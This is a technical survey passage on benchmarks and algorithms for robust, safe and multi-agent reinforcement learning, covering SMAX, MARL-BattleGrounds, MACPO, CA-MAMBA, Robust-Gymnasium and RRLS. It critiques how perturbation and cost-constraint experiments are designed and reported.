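JaxMARL is a collection of multi-agent environments and algorithms written in JAX, a programming library that can run many copies of a simulation on one graphics processor. Its interface resembles PettingZoo's. Its SMAX environment simulates StarCraft-style battles without running StarCraft II. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann et al., 2026) describes SMAX units as only moving and shooting, with differences in health, speed and range. A SMAX win rate therefore can't be treated as a SMAC win rate, even when the armies are similar.

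MARL-BattleGrounds follows JaxMARL's interface. On one graphics card, its simulator runs 50,000 steps of five-against-five games per second. A game lasts at most 300 steps, so this is at least 166 games per second, excluding the time the policies take to choose their actions. At this speed, a tester can test many seeds and perturbation strengths and train a new adversary for each team. The game's state is an explicit data structure, which makes it easier to start every team's recovery test from the same disturbed positions.

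The suite has five classes of fighter with different abilities and 52 maps, of which 42 are for training, five for choosing between policies and five for the final test. Hawili and colleagues compared it with 16 earlier suites and found that none held out maps for evaluation. Held-out maps matter because the rules involve no chance, as in a SMAC battle with a fixed start, so a team could otherwise memorise its moves.

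Perturbing one agent in this suite can affect its teammates, because by default each agent also receives its living teammates' sensor readings. Corrupting an agent's readings before it shares them would disturb the whole team, while corrupting only what that agent receives would not. Testers who perturb "one agent" therefore need to specify which of the two they mean.

The strongest learned policy, trained with a version of IPPO with memory, lost to all three scripted opponents after 40 million training steps. After 250 million, it won 579 of 600 games against them on the held-out maps. Testing only on those maps would have missed two weaknesses. No system solved any of the eight endgame tests, in which a team must win from a nearly lost position, and learned agents played poorly with unfamiliar partners.

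Other new suites include *TABX* (2026), a fast battle simulator, and *AssemblyGrid v1* (2026), in which robots form temporary groups to make products. *Coopetition-Gym v1* covers situations where agents partly cooperate and partly compete. In 2025, Li and colleagues released the code for their 82,620 experiments. The code adds perturbations between the agents and the environment, and it includes SMAC, SMACv2 and Multi-Agent MuJoCo as well as the study's own four domains.

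The older suites remain in use. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses SMAC and SMACv2, and *Flowing Faster to Coordinate* (2026) describes Multi-Agent MuJoCo as widely used.

### The suite can decide the conclusion

In Li and colleagues' test of parameter sharing, the conclusion depended on the suite. Without perturbations, switching off sharing lowered the return of MAPPO teams in SMAC, raised it in Multi-Agent MuJoCo, and changed it by only about 1 per cent in a third suite, which consists of simple games with moving particles.

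Li and colleagues attribute the harm from sharing a network to the robots' agents controlling different joints. This explanation fits HalfCheetah 6x1, where a shared network has to learn to move both a thigh and a foot. It fits Ant 4x2 less well, because each agent controls one hip and one ankle. Ant's legs point in different directions, though, so the same torques push the body different ways, which may be enough to make sharing harmful.

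The same reasoning gives predictions for suites that Li and colleagues did not include in this comparison. In SMACv2, any agent may receive any unit type, so each has to learn every role, and sharing a network should help. Melting Pot's universalisation tests, where every player is a copy of one policy, should also favour agents trained that way. Neither prediction covers perturbed teams, where a shared network could be more fragile because a false observation that misleads one agent may mislead them all.

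Rankings of algorithms can change even within a suite. Hawili and colleagues cite a re-analysis in which QMIX lost its lead over VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' value estimates, on six of SMAC's 14 maps that researchers commonly choose. They also cite an agent in a football simulator that learned to beat a frozen earlier agent but played poorly against the built-in opponent.

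## Tasks with both safety constraints and several agents

A warehouse with several delivery robots needs both multi-agent and safety tests, because the robots share a job and each can cause an accident. With several agents, a designer also has to decide which agents' safety costs count toward which agents' limits.

### Costs for each agent and costs for the team

The usual model is the constrained Markov game. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, give the whole team one reward but give every agent i its own expected cost Cᵢ(π) and its own limit dᵢ:

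maximise J(π) subject to Cᵢ(π) ≤ dᵢ for every agent i

Other researchers set a single limit for the team. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (Shmueli and Shperberg, 2026) requires the agents' average cost to stay at or below d.

Suppose two robots, A and B, use a corridor that runs beside a walkway for people. Each robot has a cost of 1 for every step it spends on the walkway, and a limit of 25 per episode. A stops in the corridor to unload, and B spends 40 steps on the walkway to get around it. A's choice caused B to break its limit, but A's own cost is 0 because it never entered the walkway. A team limit of 25 on the average cost, or 50 on the sum, would not reveal the violation, because the average is 20 and the sum is 40.

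In the model of Gu, Kuba and colleagues, an agent's cost at each step depends on the current state and that agent's own action. Other agents affect that cost only by changing later states, as A does by blocking the corridor. In their example, a car that runs a red light may not endanger pedestrians itself, but the traffic it disrupts may do so a little later.

Some costs cannot be divided between agents. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) describes three robots carrying a large load towards an obstacle. To clear it, one robot has to push sideways while the other two keep moving forwards. If all three receive the same penalty when the load hits the obstacle, they get conflicting corrections and can deadlock.

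Their method divides each increase in the team's cost according to how strongly each robot's action influenced the violation. Suppose the cost rises by 0.4 and three robots' influences are 6, 1 and 1. Their shares are 75, 12.5 and 12.5 per cent, and the method assigns them costs of 0.9, 0.15 and 0.15, which average 0.4. The shares reflect only the size of the influence, so a robot that is already pushing the load clear may also receive a large share. Calculating the influences requires differentiable dynamics. In the load-carrying task, teams trained this way succeeded safely 1.6 to 5.1 times as often as teams trained with other constrained methods.

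### MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian

Gu, Kuba and colleagues also introduced two algorithms that later studies use as baselines. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes one of them, Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO), as the first safe multi-agent algorithm that learns without a model of the environment. It extends the single-agent algorithm CPO to teams. The agents update one at a time in random order, and each takes account of the updates before its own. The theory limits how much agent i's cost can rise in one round:

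Cᵢ(new) ≤ Cᵢ(old) + Lᵢ + νᵢ Σ KLₕ, summed over all agents h

Lᵢ is the estimated effect of agent i's own new policy. KLₕ measures how much agent h's action probabilities have changed in the state where they changed most. The factor νᵢ is 4γAᵢ/(1 − γ)², where Aᵢ is the most that a single action can change agent i's expected cost.

The sum covers every agent, so A may change its behaviour only as far as B's remaining allowance permits. If the team starts with a safe policy, the theory guarantees that every later policy is safe too.

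However, the guarantee requires very small policy updates. With γ = 0.99 and Aᵢ = 1, νᵢ is 39,600, so if B's cost is 5 below its limit, the KL terms must add up to less than about 0.00013. The practical version of MACPO allows each agent's policy an average KL divergence of 0.0065 over states, about 50 times as much. Each agent also checks only its own cost, so if B exceeds its limit because of where A stops, only B's update is designed to reduce B's cost. A still has an indirect reason to stop elsewhere, because deliveries slow down when B waits, which lowers the shared reward.

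MAPPO-Lagrangian, the other algorithm, adds a Lagrange multiplier to MAPPO for each constraint. It is simpler and needs less computation, but does not guarantee that the constraints hold.

In Gu, Kuba and colleagues' experiments, with five seeds per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian quickly learned to keep their costs within the limits, while IPPO, MAPPO and HAPPO exceeded them by wide margins. MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward than MACPO, but neither earned more than HAPPO, which ignores the cost, on any task.

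### The main environments

Gu, Kuba and colleagues tested the algorithms on Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, which keeps the robots, rewards and joint splits of Multi-Agent MuJoCo and adds obstacles. Safety-Gymnasium has multi-agent versions of its speed-limit tasks that split the same robots' joints in the same way.

| Task | A step costs 1 when | Limit d |
|---|---|---|
| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, Ant | the body is within 1.8 m of a corridor wall, or the robot topples over | 0.2 |
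| Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, HalfCheetah | the body is within 9 m of a moving obstacle | 5 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, Ant 2x4 | the body moves faster than 2.522 m/s | 25 |
| Safety-Gymnasium, HalfCheetah 2x3 | the body moves faster than 3.227 m/s | 25 |

"HalfCheetah 2x3" is therefore a task about avoiding obstacles in one suite and about speed in the other. The limits also differ. In a 1,000-step episode, a limit of 25 allows 25 unsafe steps, while a limit of 0.2 allows one unsafe step in every five episodes.

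All four costs depend on the robot's body, which the agents share, so every agent has the same cost and the case of A and B cannot arise. Shmueli and Shperberg acknowledge that this is true of their own experiments, which used the Safety-Gymnasium tasks and StarCraft battles, and say they did not test costs assigned to individual agents.

Safe Multi-Agent Isaac Gym has tasks with robotic hands. In the task that Zhu and colleagues attacked, six agents work together to turn an object. Their model sets a separate cost limit for each agent, but they report only the agents' total cost. Corrupted observations raised this total, making the team less safe, but the results don't show whether the corrupted agents or the others incurred the extra cost.

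### Learning a constraint in imagination

MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian need millions of steps of experience, which would be slow and dangerous to collect on real robots. Shmueli and Shperberg's method, CA-MAMBA, does most of its training in a learned simulator, called a world model:

1. The team acts in the real environment (here, MuJoCo or StarCraft) and records its observations, rewards and costs.
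2. The world model learns to predict what happens next, including each agent's cost.
3. The policy practises on short imagined episodes of 14 steps.
4. After each real episode, the algorithm adjusts the price β, a Lagrange multiplier, by a small step size α times the episode's excess cost.

Shmueli and Shperberg set the penalty from real rather than imagined cost because the world model tends to underestimate cost, as it did in 17 of the 18 runs they checked. In two configurations they examined closely, the underestimate was about a third of the real cost.

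They compared the methods on the speed-limited HalfCheetah 2x3 with d = 5, close to the value Gu, Kuba and colleagues used for obstacles. Each row is a mean over three runs, and the last CA-MAMBA row gives two separate sets of runs.

| Method | Training steps | Return | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA-MAMBA, default step size | 1 million | 1,974 | 18.2 |
| CA-MAMBA, step size ten times larger | 1 million | 1,481 | 4.6 |
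| CA-MAMBA, price fixed at 1 | 1 million | 1,954 and 1,985 | 0.6 and 2.4 |
| MACPO | 1 million | 181 | 0.0 |
| MACPO | 10 million | 1,317 | 5.0 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 1 million | 775 | 0.2 |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 10 million | 1,138 | 0.1 |

With the larger step size, CA-MAMBA earned more reward in 1 million steps than either baseline did in 10 million, and its mean cost was within the limit. With the default step size, it exceeded the limit by a factor of 3.6. The Lagrange multiplier rises slowly at this setting because the step size α is 0.00001 and the multiplier is updated only four times per episode. A team that exceeded the limit by 20 in each of 1,000 episodes would end with a multiplier of only 0.8.

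The three runs with the larger step size had a mean cost of 4.6, but the standard deviation between runs was 2.0, so they do not establish that the expected cost is below the limit of 5. The mean was also over the limit at 800,000 and 900,000 steps. Fixing the weight on cost at 1, equal to the weight on reward, worked better, and all six runs ended within the limit.

This advantage does not hold on every task. On the two Ant tasks with tight limits, none of CA-MAMBA's rules for learning the penalty for violating the constraints met the limit after 1 million steps, while MAPPO-Lagrangian met both limits after 10 million. CA-MAMBA also needs more computing time per step. It took about 4.5 hours to run a million steps of HalfCheetah, compared with 1.1 for MACPO and 0.7 for MAPPO-Lagrangian, so it is most useful when real experience is scarce.

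### Low cost from a robot that has not learned to run

MACPO after 1 million steps has the lowest cost in the table, but its return is only 181. A cheetah that ran at exactly the speed limit for 1,000 steps would earn about 3,200, before the penalty for large torques. MACPO's cheetah stayed under the limit because it was barely moving. Shmueli and Shperberg attribute such results to "an undeveloped gait rather than constraint satisfaction".

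More training can remove this kind of safety. On Ant 2x4 with d = 25, CA-MAMBA had a cost of zero and a return of 836 after 100,000 steps. At 800,000 steps, its return was 1,794 and its cost was 83. By 1 million steps, the penalty had brought the cost down to 17, with a return of 1,836. Testing only the earliest policy would have missed the rise in cost.

The baselines can stay slow for a long time. After 10 million steps on HalfCheetah, MAPPO-Lagrangian had a return of 1,138 with a cost limit of 5 and 1,141 with a cost limit of 25, and its cost was about zero both times. Since a limit five times looser made almost no difference, the final limit was probably not what kept the robot slow.

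A policy that has learned little would also do well in a robustness test. False speed readings can hardly push a robot over 3.227 metres per second if it has never learned to run at half that speed. The slower cars that Fan and colleagues attacked stayed within their constraints for a similar reason, although those cars did drive. A low cost under perturbation therefore means little unless the tester also reports the return, ideally alongside the return of a team trained without the constraint.

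The definition of cost can also remove the loophole. In Shmueli and Shperberg's StarCraft battles, the cost is the number of units the team loses, and surviving units normally count as lost if the battle ends with enemies still alive. A team that avoids combat therefore gets the highest cost instead of the lowest. With eight marines on each side and the weight on cost fixed at 5, the agents still learned to avoid combat, won no battles and had the full cost of 8. With a weight of 1, they won 97 per cent of battles at a cost of 1.75, compared with 63 per cent and 5.28 when they ignored cost.

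### Counting any violation

An average cost of 4.6 is compatible with speeding in every episode. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph Form*, use a stricter measure, in which an episode counts as a violation if the team breaks a constraint at any moment. They report the share of such episodes among 100 test episodes. Two imaginary teams show how far the measures can differ:

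| Unsafe steps | Average cost | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 in every episode | 4 | 100% |
| 400 in one episode out of 100 | 4 | 1% |

Both teams meet an average limit of 5. The violation rate suits a constraint such as avoiding collisions, where a single breach is an accident, but it doesn't measure how long a breach lasts. A hundred episodes are also too few to show that violations are very rare.

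Their algorithm trains for this stricter goal. It treats the task as minimising a penalty, such as the distance to a destination. It uses the epigraph form, with a target z for the total penalty, and applies the constraint to the worst future moment instead of the average cost. Earlier methods of this kind drew z at random during training, which made learning noisy. Wang and colleagues instead calculate the smallest z that the current value estimates allow.

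In small navigation tasks and versions of Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo, their method had the lowest or nearly the lowest task penalty and violation rate throughout. The comparison favours it somewhat, because MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian normally aim to keep an average within a limit. In one task, MACPO's agents avoided the obstacles by retreating towards the corners and did not go efficiently to their targets, so a team can also have a low violation rate while performing its task poorly.

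### Perturbation tests of safe teams

Few studies have tested how disturbances affect teams of agents that must respect safety constraints. Zhu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that attacks on the safety of such teams "remain barely studied", and they believe theirs is the first study of how vulnerable these teams are to adversarial attacks.

Earlier work on uncertain observations dealt with driving. *Safety Guaranteed Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Control* (2023) covers safe planning and control for connected autonomous vehicles whose state information is uncertain. In *Fault-Tolerant MARL for CAVs under Observation Perturbations for Highway On-Ramp Merging*, Shi, Pei and colleagues (2025) train vehicles together with an adversary that injects faults into their observations. Each vehicle learns to detect faults from how its readings normally relate to one another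 across space and time, and to reconstruct a credible observation. This tests fault tolerance, and the abstract does not mention a cost limit.

Besides the MAPPO-Lagrangian team, Zhu and colleagues attacked two hand-task teams trained with other safe algorithms, corrupting three of the six agents. One team had a cost of 7.2 without an attack, 8.1 under random noise and 26.3 under the attack. The other's cost rose from 26.9 to 46.9 under noise and 50.1 under the attack. Testing with random noise alone would have revealed the second team's weakness but not the first's.

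With two or three corrupted agents, the attack on the first of these teams did the most damage at a budget of about ε = 0.06 and less at larger budgets. Testing only the largest ε could therefore underestimate the risk.

Zhu and colleagues suggest detecting such attacks by comparing the team's own cost estimates with the actual cost. This check would need careful calibration, since CA-MAMBA's world model underestimated cost by about a third when it was not under attack.

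Two of the studies above include other kinds of disturbances. Wang and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the agents' movement in three navigation tasks. A variance of 0.1 made almost no difference, but variances of 0.5 and 1.0 led to unstable or failed policies. They attribute this to the noise giving the algorithm misleading training signals, so the experiment measures how well the method learns in a noisy environment, not how a trained policy handles new noise.

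Shmueli and Shperberg removed the messages that CA-MAMBA's agents send each other when they act, but kept them in the imagined training. On HalfCheetah with a cost limit of 25, the return fell from 2,527 to 982 and the mean cost rose from 16.6 to 64.4. The cost had a standard deviation of 104 across the three runs, and the mean cost had been 2.9 at 900,000 steps. On Ant 4x2, removing the messages did not noticeably change the return or the cost.

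## Robust-Gymnasium: one suite for standard, safe and multi-agent tasks

Researchers who tested safe multi-agent teams under perturbation each wrote their own perturbations and chose their own budgets. Robust-Gymnasium builds the perturbations into the suite. Gu and colleagues presented it at ICLR 2025, with tasks for single robots, robots under a safety constraint, and teams. At the time, they knew of only one other benchmark made for robustness, RRLS, which has six single-agent tasks.

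### Eleven sets of tasks

The tasks come from eleven existing collections, nearly all of them simulated robots.

| Set | Tasks | What the agent controls |
|---|---|---|
| Robosuite | 12 | Robot arms that open doors, stack blocks or pass objects |
| MAMuJoCo | 12 | MuJoCo robots whose joints are divided among several agents |
| Gymnasium-MuJoCo | 11 | Standard robots such as the walker, the ant and the cheetah |
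| Safety MuJoCo | 9 | The same kinds of robot, with a cost |
| Dexterous Hand | 5 | A robotic hand that turns an egg, a pen or a block |
| Adroit | 4 | The same hand on a moving arm |
| Fetch | 4 | An arm that pushes, slides or picks up objects |
| HumanoidBench | 4 | A humanoid with two dexterous hands |
| Box2D | 3 | Simple two-dimensional games, such as car racing |
| Maze | 2 | A ball or a four-legged robot looking for a goal |
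| Franka Kitchen | not stated | An arm that opens a microwave, moves a kettle and so on |

The ten sets with a stated size add up to 66 tasks, which fits the "over sixty" in the paper. The *Overview* in Robust-Gymnasium's online documentation gives at least 170 and describes the suite as still in development. Much of the gap may come from counting versions separately. The MuJoCo page lists four versions of each of its eleven robots, which makes 44.

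A user builds a perturbed task by choosing a task, then one or more disruptors and how they act, and finally when they act. A user can combine disruptors, so a robot may have noisy sensors while something pushes it. Disruptors can act on every step, at fixed or random intervals, or only during testing.

### One time step

Gu and colleagues describe all of this with one model, a Markov decision process with disruptors added at several points. For the two-legged walker, one time step runs as follows:

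1. The simulator holds the true state sₜ, in which the torso is 1.25 metres high, and the true reward rₜ.
2. The observation disruptor replaces both. The policy receives s̃ₜ = D_s(sₜ), with a height of perhaps 1.35 metres, and the learning algorithm receives r̃ₜ = D_r(rₜ).
3. The policy chooses an action aₜ from what it observed, for example a hip torque of 0.4.
4. The action disruptor changes the action to ãₜ = D_a(aₜ), a torque of 0.5.
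5. The environment disruptor decides which physics apply. Gravity might be 14.7 instead of the usual 9.81.
6. The simulator computes the next state and reward from the true state sₜ and the executed action ãₜ.

The aim is to maximise the expected sum of true rewards up to the end of the episode:

max over π: E[ Σ r(sₖ, ãₖ) ]

The formula is the average return under whatever disruptors the user has switched on. It doesn't take a minimum over possible disturbances, so a worst-case score depends on how good an adversary the user supplies.

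Gu and colleagues say they will extend the framework to safe and multi-agent learning, but the published model covers only one agent with one reward, and has no cost or cost limit. Their safe experiments nevertheless disturb the observed cost. Because the model doesn't define a cost, the reader has to infer that the constraint applies to the true cost, as the objective applies to the true reward.

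The paper distinguishes four modes of disturbance:

| Mode | Where it acts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any disruptor | Gaussian noise on the observed state |
| Adversarial | Any disruptor | An opponent picks a false state within a permitted range |
| Internal dynamic shift | Environment | The robot's torso grows from 0.3 to 0.5 in length |
| External disturbance | Environment | Wind changes, or a second robot arm gets in the way |

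The second arm appears in MultiRobustDoor, a task that Gu and colleagues wrote, where one arm tries to stop the other from opening a door. The task is the suite's closest match to the hostile blocker that Gleave and colleagues trained, though in a setting with one learning agent.

The documentation differs from the paper on the adversarial mode. According to Robust-Gymnasium's *Disruptor Modules*, an adversary can disturb observations and actions but not the environment, so anyone who wants an adversary that picks the worst-case friction will probably have to write one.

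### Configuring a perturbed task

Robust-Gymnasium's *Quick Start* shows how a user sets this up. The settings travel with the action every time the program advances the simulation:

```
args = get_config().parse_args()
args.noise_factor = "state"        # disturb the observation
args.noise_type = "gauss"          # with Gaussian noise
args.noise_sigma = 0.1             # standard deviation
args.llm_disturb_interval = 100    # on every 100th step

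result = env.step({"action": action, "robust_config": args})
```

Setting `noise_factor` to "action" or "reward" applies the noise to the agent's actions or rewards, and "robust_force" and "robust_shape" change the robot's joints or body. Changing these settings is much less work than writing a new wrapper for each study, and two groups that share a settings file can apply the same kind and strength of noise. The `step` call returns five values, whereas Safety-Gymnasium's returns six because it returns the cost separately.

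Robust-Gymnasium also prints the code for its ant task, which draws one random number and adds it to every part of the observation. If the draw is 0.1, the ant's height, joint angles and speeds all read 0.1 too large. Faulty sensors would usually err in different directions, but a shared offset only moves the 27-number observation along a single line, so the test leaves out most of the errors a real robot would meet. Action noise works the same way, with one offset for all eight torques.

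How often the noise is applied matters as much as its size. The *Quick Start* example disturbs the humanoid's observation on every 500th step, or twice in a full episode of 1,000 steps, and almost any policy would look robust at that rate. The example also has two settings for the target of the noise, one set to "state" and the other to "action". In the ant's code only the first has any effect, so a user who changed only the second would still be disturbing observations.

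Some of the options may not work as printed. Uniform noise on the observation uses a variable before it is defined, which would stop the program with an error. For "robust_force" and "robust_shape", the printed code rewrites the file that describes the robot and restores it at the end of the step, but does not load the new file into the running simulator. A tester should confirm that the robot moves differently before reporting that it coped with the change.

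These faults are common in new software. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey first released in 2024 that now covers Robust-Gymnasium, describes both it and RRLS as less mature and less widely used than robustness libraries in the rest of machine learning.

### What the safe and multi-agent tasks allow

Safety MuJoCo has nine tasks: Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper, Walker2d, Swimmer, Humanoid, HumanoidStandup, Pusher and Reacher. The constraints include speed limits and not falling over. The robots resemble those in Safety-Gymnasium's speed-limit tasks, but the numbers are not comparable. The safe experiments use a cost limit of 0.04, while Safety-Gymnasium uses 25, so the two suites must measure cost on different scales.

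The twelve multi-agent entries cover 20 ways of dividing robots among agents, since some robots, such as Ant and HalfCheetah, appear with several splits. Most are the divided robots of Multi-Agent MuJoCo. Robust-Gymnasium's *Robust Multi-Agent Tasks* page lists an Ant 4x1 split, which would leave four of the ant's eight joints without an agent. The page's sample program uses 8x1 instead. It builds perturbation settings but passes only the plain actions to the simulator, so a user who copied it would probably be testing an undisturbed ant.

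The paper's own tables show which disturbances each set supports.

| Set | Observation | Action | Reward | Cost | Dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gymnasium-MuJoCo | yes | yes | yes | no cost in task | yes |
| Robosuite | yes | yes | yes | no cost in task | yes |
| Safety MuJoCo | yes | yes | yes | not listed | not listed |
| MAMuJoCo | yes | yes | yes | no cost in task | not listed |

The overview in Robust-Gymnasium's documentation says that all its task families include disturbed dynamics, but the documentation's multi-agent page and the paper both have columns only for state, action and reward disturbances in multi-agent tasks. The paper more carefully states that not every task set supports every disturbance.

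Zubia and colleagues found that a robot trained to avoid hazards could exceed its cost limit many times over when mass and friction changed, but Robust-Gymnasium lists no Safety MuJoCo setting for repeating that test. Adding one should not be hard, because Safety MuJoCo uses the same physics engine as the single-agent robots. The table of safe tasks also omits noise on the cost signal, the one disturbance that exists only in safe reinforcement learning, even though Gu and colleagues used it in an experiment.

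### PPO and SAC with noisy sensors and motors

The first experiments use HalfCheetah, the two-legged runner, with PPO and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic, an algorithm that learns from stored experience and rewards varied actions). Gu and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 or 0.15 to the observation or the action. Performance fell as the noise grew, and PPO's fell most when the noise appeared only in testing. They report the results only as learning curves, so the size of each drop is hard to state precisely.

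A separate experiment added noise to the reward. In the version labelled "post-training", PPO learned with the noise and was tested without it, the opposite of what the term means elsewhere in the paper. Policies trained on noisy rewards sometimes did better in this clean test than the policy trained without noise. This is a result about training rather than robustness, because the test had no disturbance.

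Other tests varied how often the noise came. On the ant, PPO's return fell progressively as action noise on every 50th step rose from 0.01 to 0.05 to 0.1, and observation noise of 0.15 did more harm every 50 steps than every 100. Both effects are in the expected direction, but the size of the first is hard to believe, because the ant's torques run from −1 to 1 and an error of 0.1 on one step in 50 should barely disturb its gait. The paper's single-agent experiments used three seeds, so some of that ordering could be chance.

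### Algorithms designed for robustness

Gu and colleagues then tested four algorithms designed to cope with disturbances. OMPO, which targets changes in dynamics, ran on an ant with shifting gravity and wind and on a one-legged hopper whose torso and foot changed length. Robust-Gymnasium's *Robust MuJoCo Tasks* gives the formula for the ant, where i is a counter that rises during training:

gravity = 14.715 + 4.905 × sin(0.5 i)

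Gravity therefore varies between one and two times its normal strength. OMPO's return was considerably lower than under unchanging conditions. Part of that loss is unavoidable, because an ant cannot run as well in double gravity however it is trained. To measure that part, one would need the return of a policy trained and tested at each fixed gravity.

The other three, RSC, ATLA and DBC, learned to open a door and lift an object with a robot arm. The distance to the door changed together with the height of its handle, and the object's position changed together with its colour. RSC had the steadiest reward. ATLA trains against an adversary that distorts observations, so it was not designed for these changes. RSC is slower because it creates extra training data while it learns.

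### Safe policies and a noisy cost signal

For safe reinforcement learning, Gu and colleagues tested two algorithms on one robot, the two-legged walker. CRPO, which was also in the CRAX comparison, switches between raising reward and lowering cost. PCRPO does the same, except in a narrow band around the cost limit, where it blends the two updates. The researchers added noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 or 0.3 to the action or the observed cost, in both training and testing.

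CRPO's performance fell quickly under both kinds of noise. PCRPO did better with noise than without it, and Gu and colleagues conclude that suitable disturbances in training may improve a policy. In a further test with noise of 0.3 on the observations, both algorithms lost reward, so PCRPO's improvement did not extend to noisy observations.

A policy can appear to improve under noise for a few reasons. Disturbed actions make the robot try more things while it learns, and Li and colleagues saw a similar benefit from extra exploration in teams. The improvement may also be chance, since Tomilin and colleagues found that results from three seeds are very uncertain. When the noise is on the cost, the algorithm may misjudge the cost and use more of its updates to raise the reward, so the return goes up because the constraint has loosened. A maximum-reward attack on a trained policy also raises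 the return and breaks the limits. Only the cost curve can show whether a higher return came with broken limits, so a claim of improvement needs both the return and cost curves at every noise level.

How much noise in the cost should matter depends on how the algorithm adds up the cost. Each update in these experiments used a batch of 150,000 steps. If the algorithm averages the cost per step, noise of 0.3 leaves an error of only 0.3 / √150,000, or about 0.0008, in the average. That is 2 per cent of the limit of 0.04 and would hardly affect CRPO. If it sums the cost over 1,000-step episodes and averages 150 of them, the error is about 0.8, nearly 20 times the limit, and the choice between raising reward and lowering cost is close to random. It is unclear from the published settings which scale the limit applies to. CRPO's sharp decline would make sense if the cost is summed over episodes,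 but would be puzzling if it is averaged per step.

Zero-mean noise is also the mildest fault a cost signal can have, because more data averages it out. A sensor that misses violations is worse. Suppose it misses half of them and PPO-Lagrangian trains with a cost limit of d = 25. The penalty weight rises until the measured cost falls to 25, when the true cost is still 50. More training data would not help, and the logged cost would be exactly at the limit. The suite's "shift" setting, which adds a constant to a signal in the ant's code, could test something similar, but Gu and colleagues report only Gaussian noise on the cost.

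### One noisy agent or two

The multi-agent experiments use HalfCheetah 2x3, with one agent per leg. Gu and colleagues trained and tested MAPPO and IPPO with noise on both agents' observations, actions or rewards, using five seeds each. Both algorithms did worse under noise. They also tested MAPPO with noise on only one of the two agents, and its performance dropped less.

They read this as showing that partial attacks do less harm. That is to be expected, because adding the same noise to one leg instead of both puts half as much disturbance into the robot. Li and colleagues' study of scope had the same problem with disturbance budgets. The suite's noise levels allow a fairer comparison. On each kind of reading, one agent with noise of 0.15 has a variance of 0.0225, and two agents with noise of 0.1 have a combined variance of 0.02. If the team lost about as much in the first case as in the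 second, scope would make no difference here. A bigger loss in the first case would mean that a team copes worse when the noise is concentrated in one agent.

HalfCheetah 2x3 is also a lenient test of teamwork. Both agents control the same body and train together under the noise, so each can adapt to the other's disturbed movements. In a post-training test, the agent controlling the front leg would face back-leg movements it had never encountered. The suite supports that test, but the paper does not report it for teams.

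### A language model as the adversary

The paper's most unusual feature is an adversary that needs no training. At set intervals, the program sends a language model the ant's current state and its last two rewards, and prompts it to alter the state values slightly if the reward has gone up. The policy then observes the values in the reply. The model is not shown the policy, and each request starts afresh, so it cannot learn which of its earlier changes worked.

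Gu and colleagues compared a language model's noise with uniform random noise on PPO's observations, keeping the size of both between 0.2 and 0.8. The language model's noise harmed PPO's performance more, and the harm was greater when the model intervened every 100 steps than every 500.

This does not yet show that the model chooses its attacks well. Noise between 0.2 and 0.8 is always positive and very large for some readings. For example, the ant counts as fallen when its torso height leaves the range from 0.2 to 1 metre, so even the smallest permitted error in height is a quarter of that range. A language model that always answered 0.8 would add 60 per cent more noise than uniform sampling, which averages 0.5, regardless of how the ant walks. A fair control would shuffle the model's own changes among the readings and apply them again. If the shuffled noise were as harmful, the damage would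 come from the size of the noise rather than from the model's choice of readings.

Robust-Gymnasium also lacks a comparison with stronger adversaries, such as the gradient attacks that Liu and colleagues used on safe policies. The language model might be useful where gradients are unavailable, for example against a closed controller, but black-box attacks such as Fan and colleagues' are an alternative there.

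### What the experiments cover

Each cell below shows whether the paper reports that combination for policies in the three settings.

| Setting | Noise only in testing | Noise in training and testing | Adversary | Changed dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | PPO on HalfCheetah | yes | language model, on PPO | yes, with algorithms built for robustness |
| Safe | no | yes, Walker2d only | no | no |
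| Multi-agent | no | yes, HalfCheetah 2x3 only | no | no |

The experiments use only one robot in each of the safe and multi-agent settings, with random noise that was also present during training, so they do not show how a trained policy copes when conditions change. They also omit the adversaries that made safe policies violate their limits in Liu and colleagues' work. The suite can run most of these tests, so these gaps reflect the paper's experiments more than the software.

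Gu and colleagues also propose an order of difficulty, from random to adversarial disturbance and from few dimensions to many, with multi-agent tasks near the hard end. The number of dimensions is a weak guide to how hard a multi-agent task is. HalfCheetah 2x3 has the same six joints as the ordinary HalfCheetah, and each agent controls three of them. It is harder because each agent's result depends on a partner, which the size of the action space does not measure.

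### RRLS: a fixed set of worst cases

The Robust Reinforcement Learning Suite, *RRLS* (Zouitine, Bertoin and colleagues, 2024), is much narrower than Robust-Gymnasium but scores policies more strictly. It varies the physical conditions of six single-agent MuJoCo robots. In the hardest version of the walker, floor friction runs from 0.1 to 4.0 (normally 0.7), torso mass from 0.1 to 5.0 (normally 3.53) and thigh mass from 0.1 to 6.0 (normally 3.93). Another version applies forces to the leg and foot. The suite tests the policy at every point on a regular grid over the ranges. Ten values each for friction, torso mass and thigh mass, for example, give 1,000 simulators. Every group that uses the default grid tests on the same simulators, and the suite reports both the lowest and the average return over them.

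Zouitine and colleagues trained five algorithms on five of the robots for five million steps, with ten seeds. They rescaled the results so that TD3, an ordinary algorithm trained only under normal conditions, scores 0 and M2TD3 scores 1. The table gives means over the five robots.

| Algorithm | What it trains against | Worst case | Average case |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Domain randomisation | Random conditions from the range | 0.52 | 1.68 |
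| M2TD3 | An adversary that picks the conditions | 1 | 1 |
| RARL | An adversary that pushes the robot | 0.33 | −0.30 |
| NR-MDP | An adversary that mixes its own action into the robot's | −0.58 | −0.58 |

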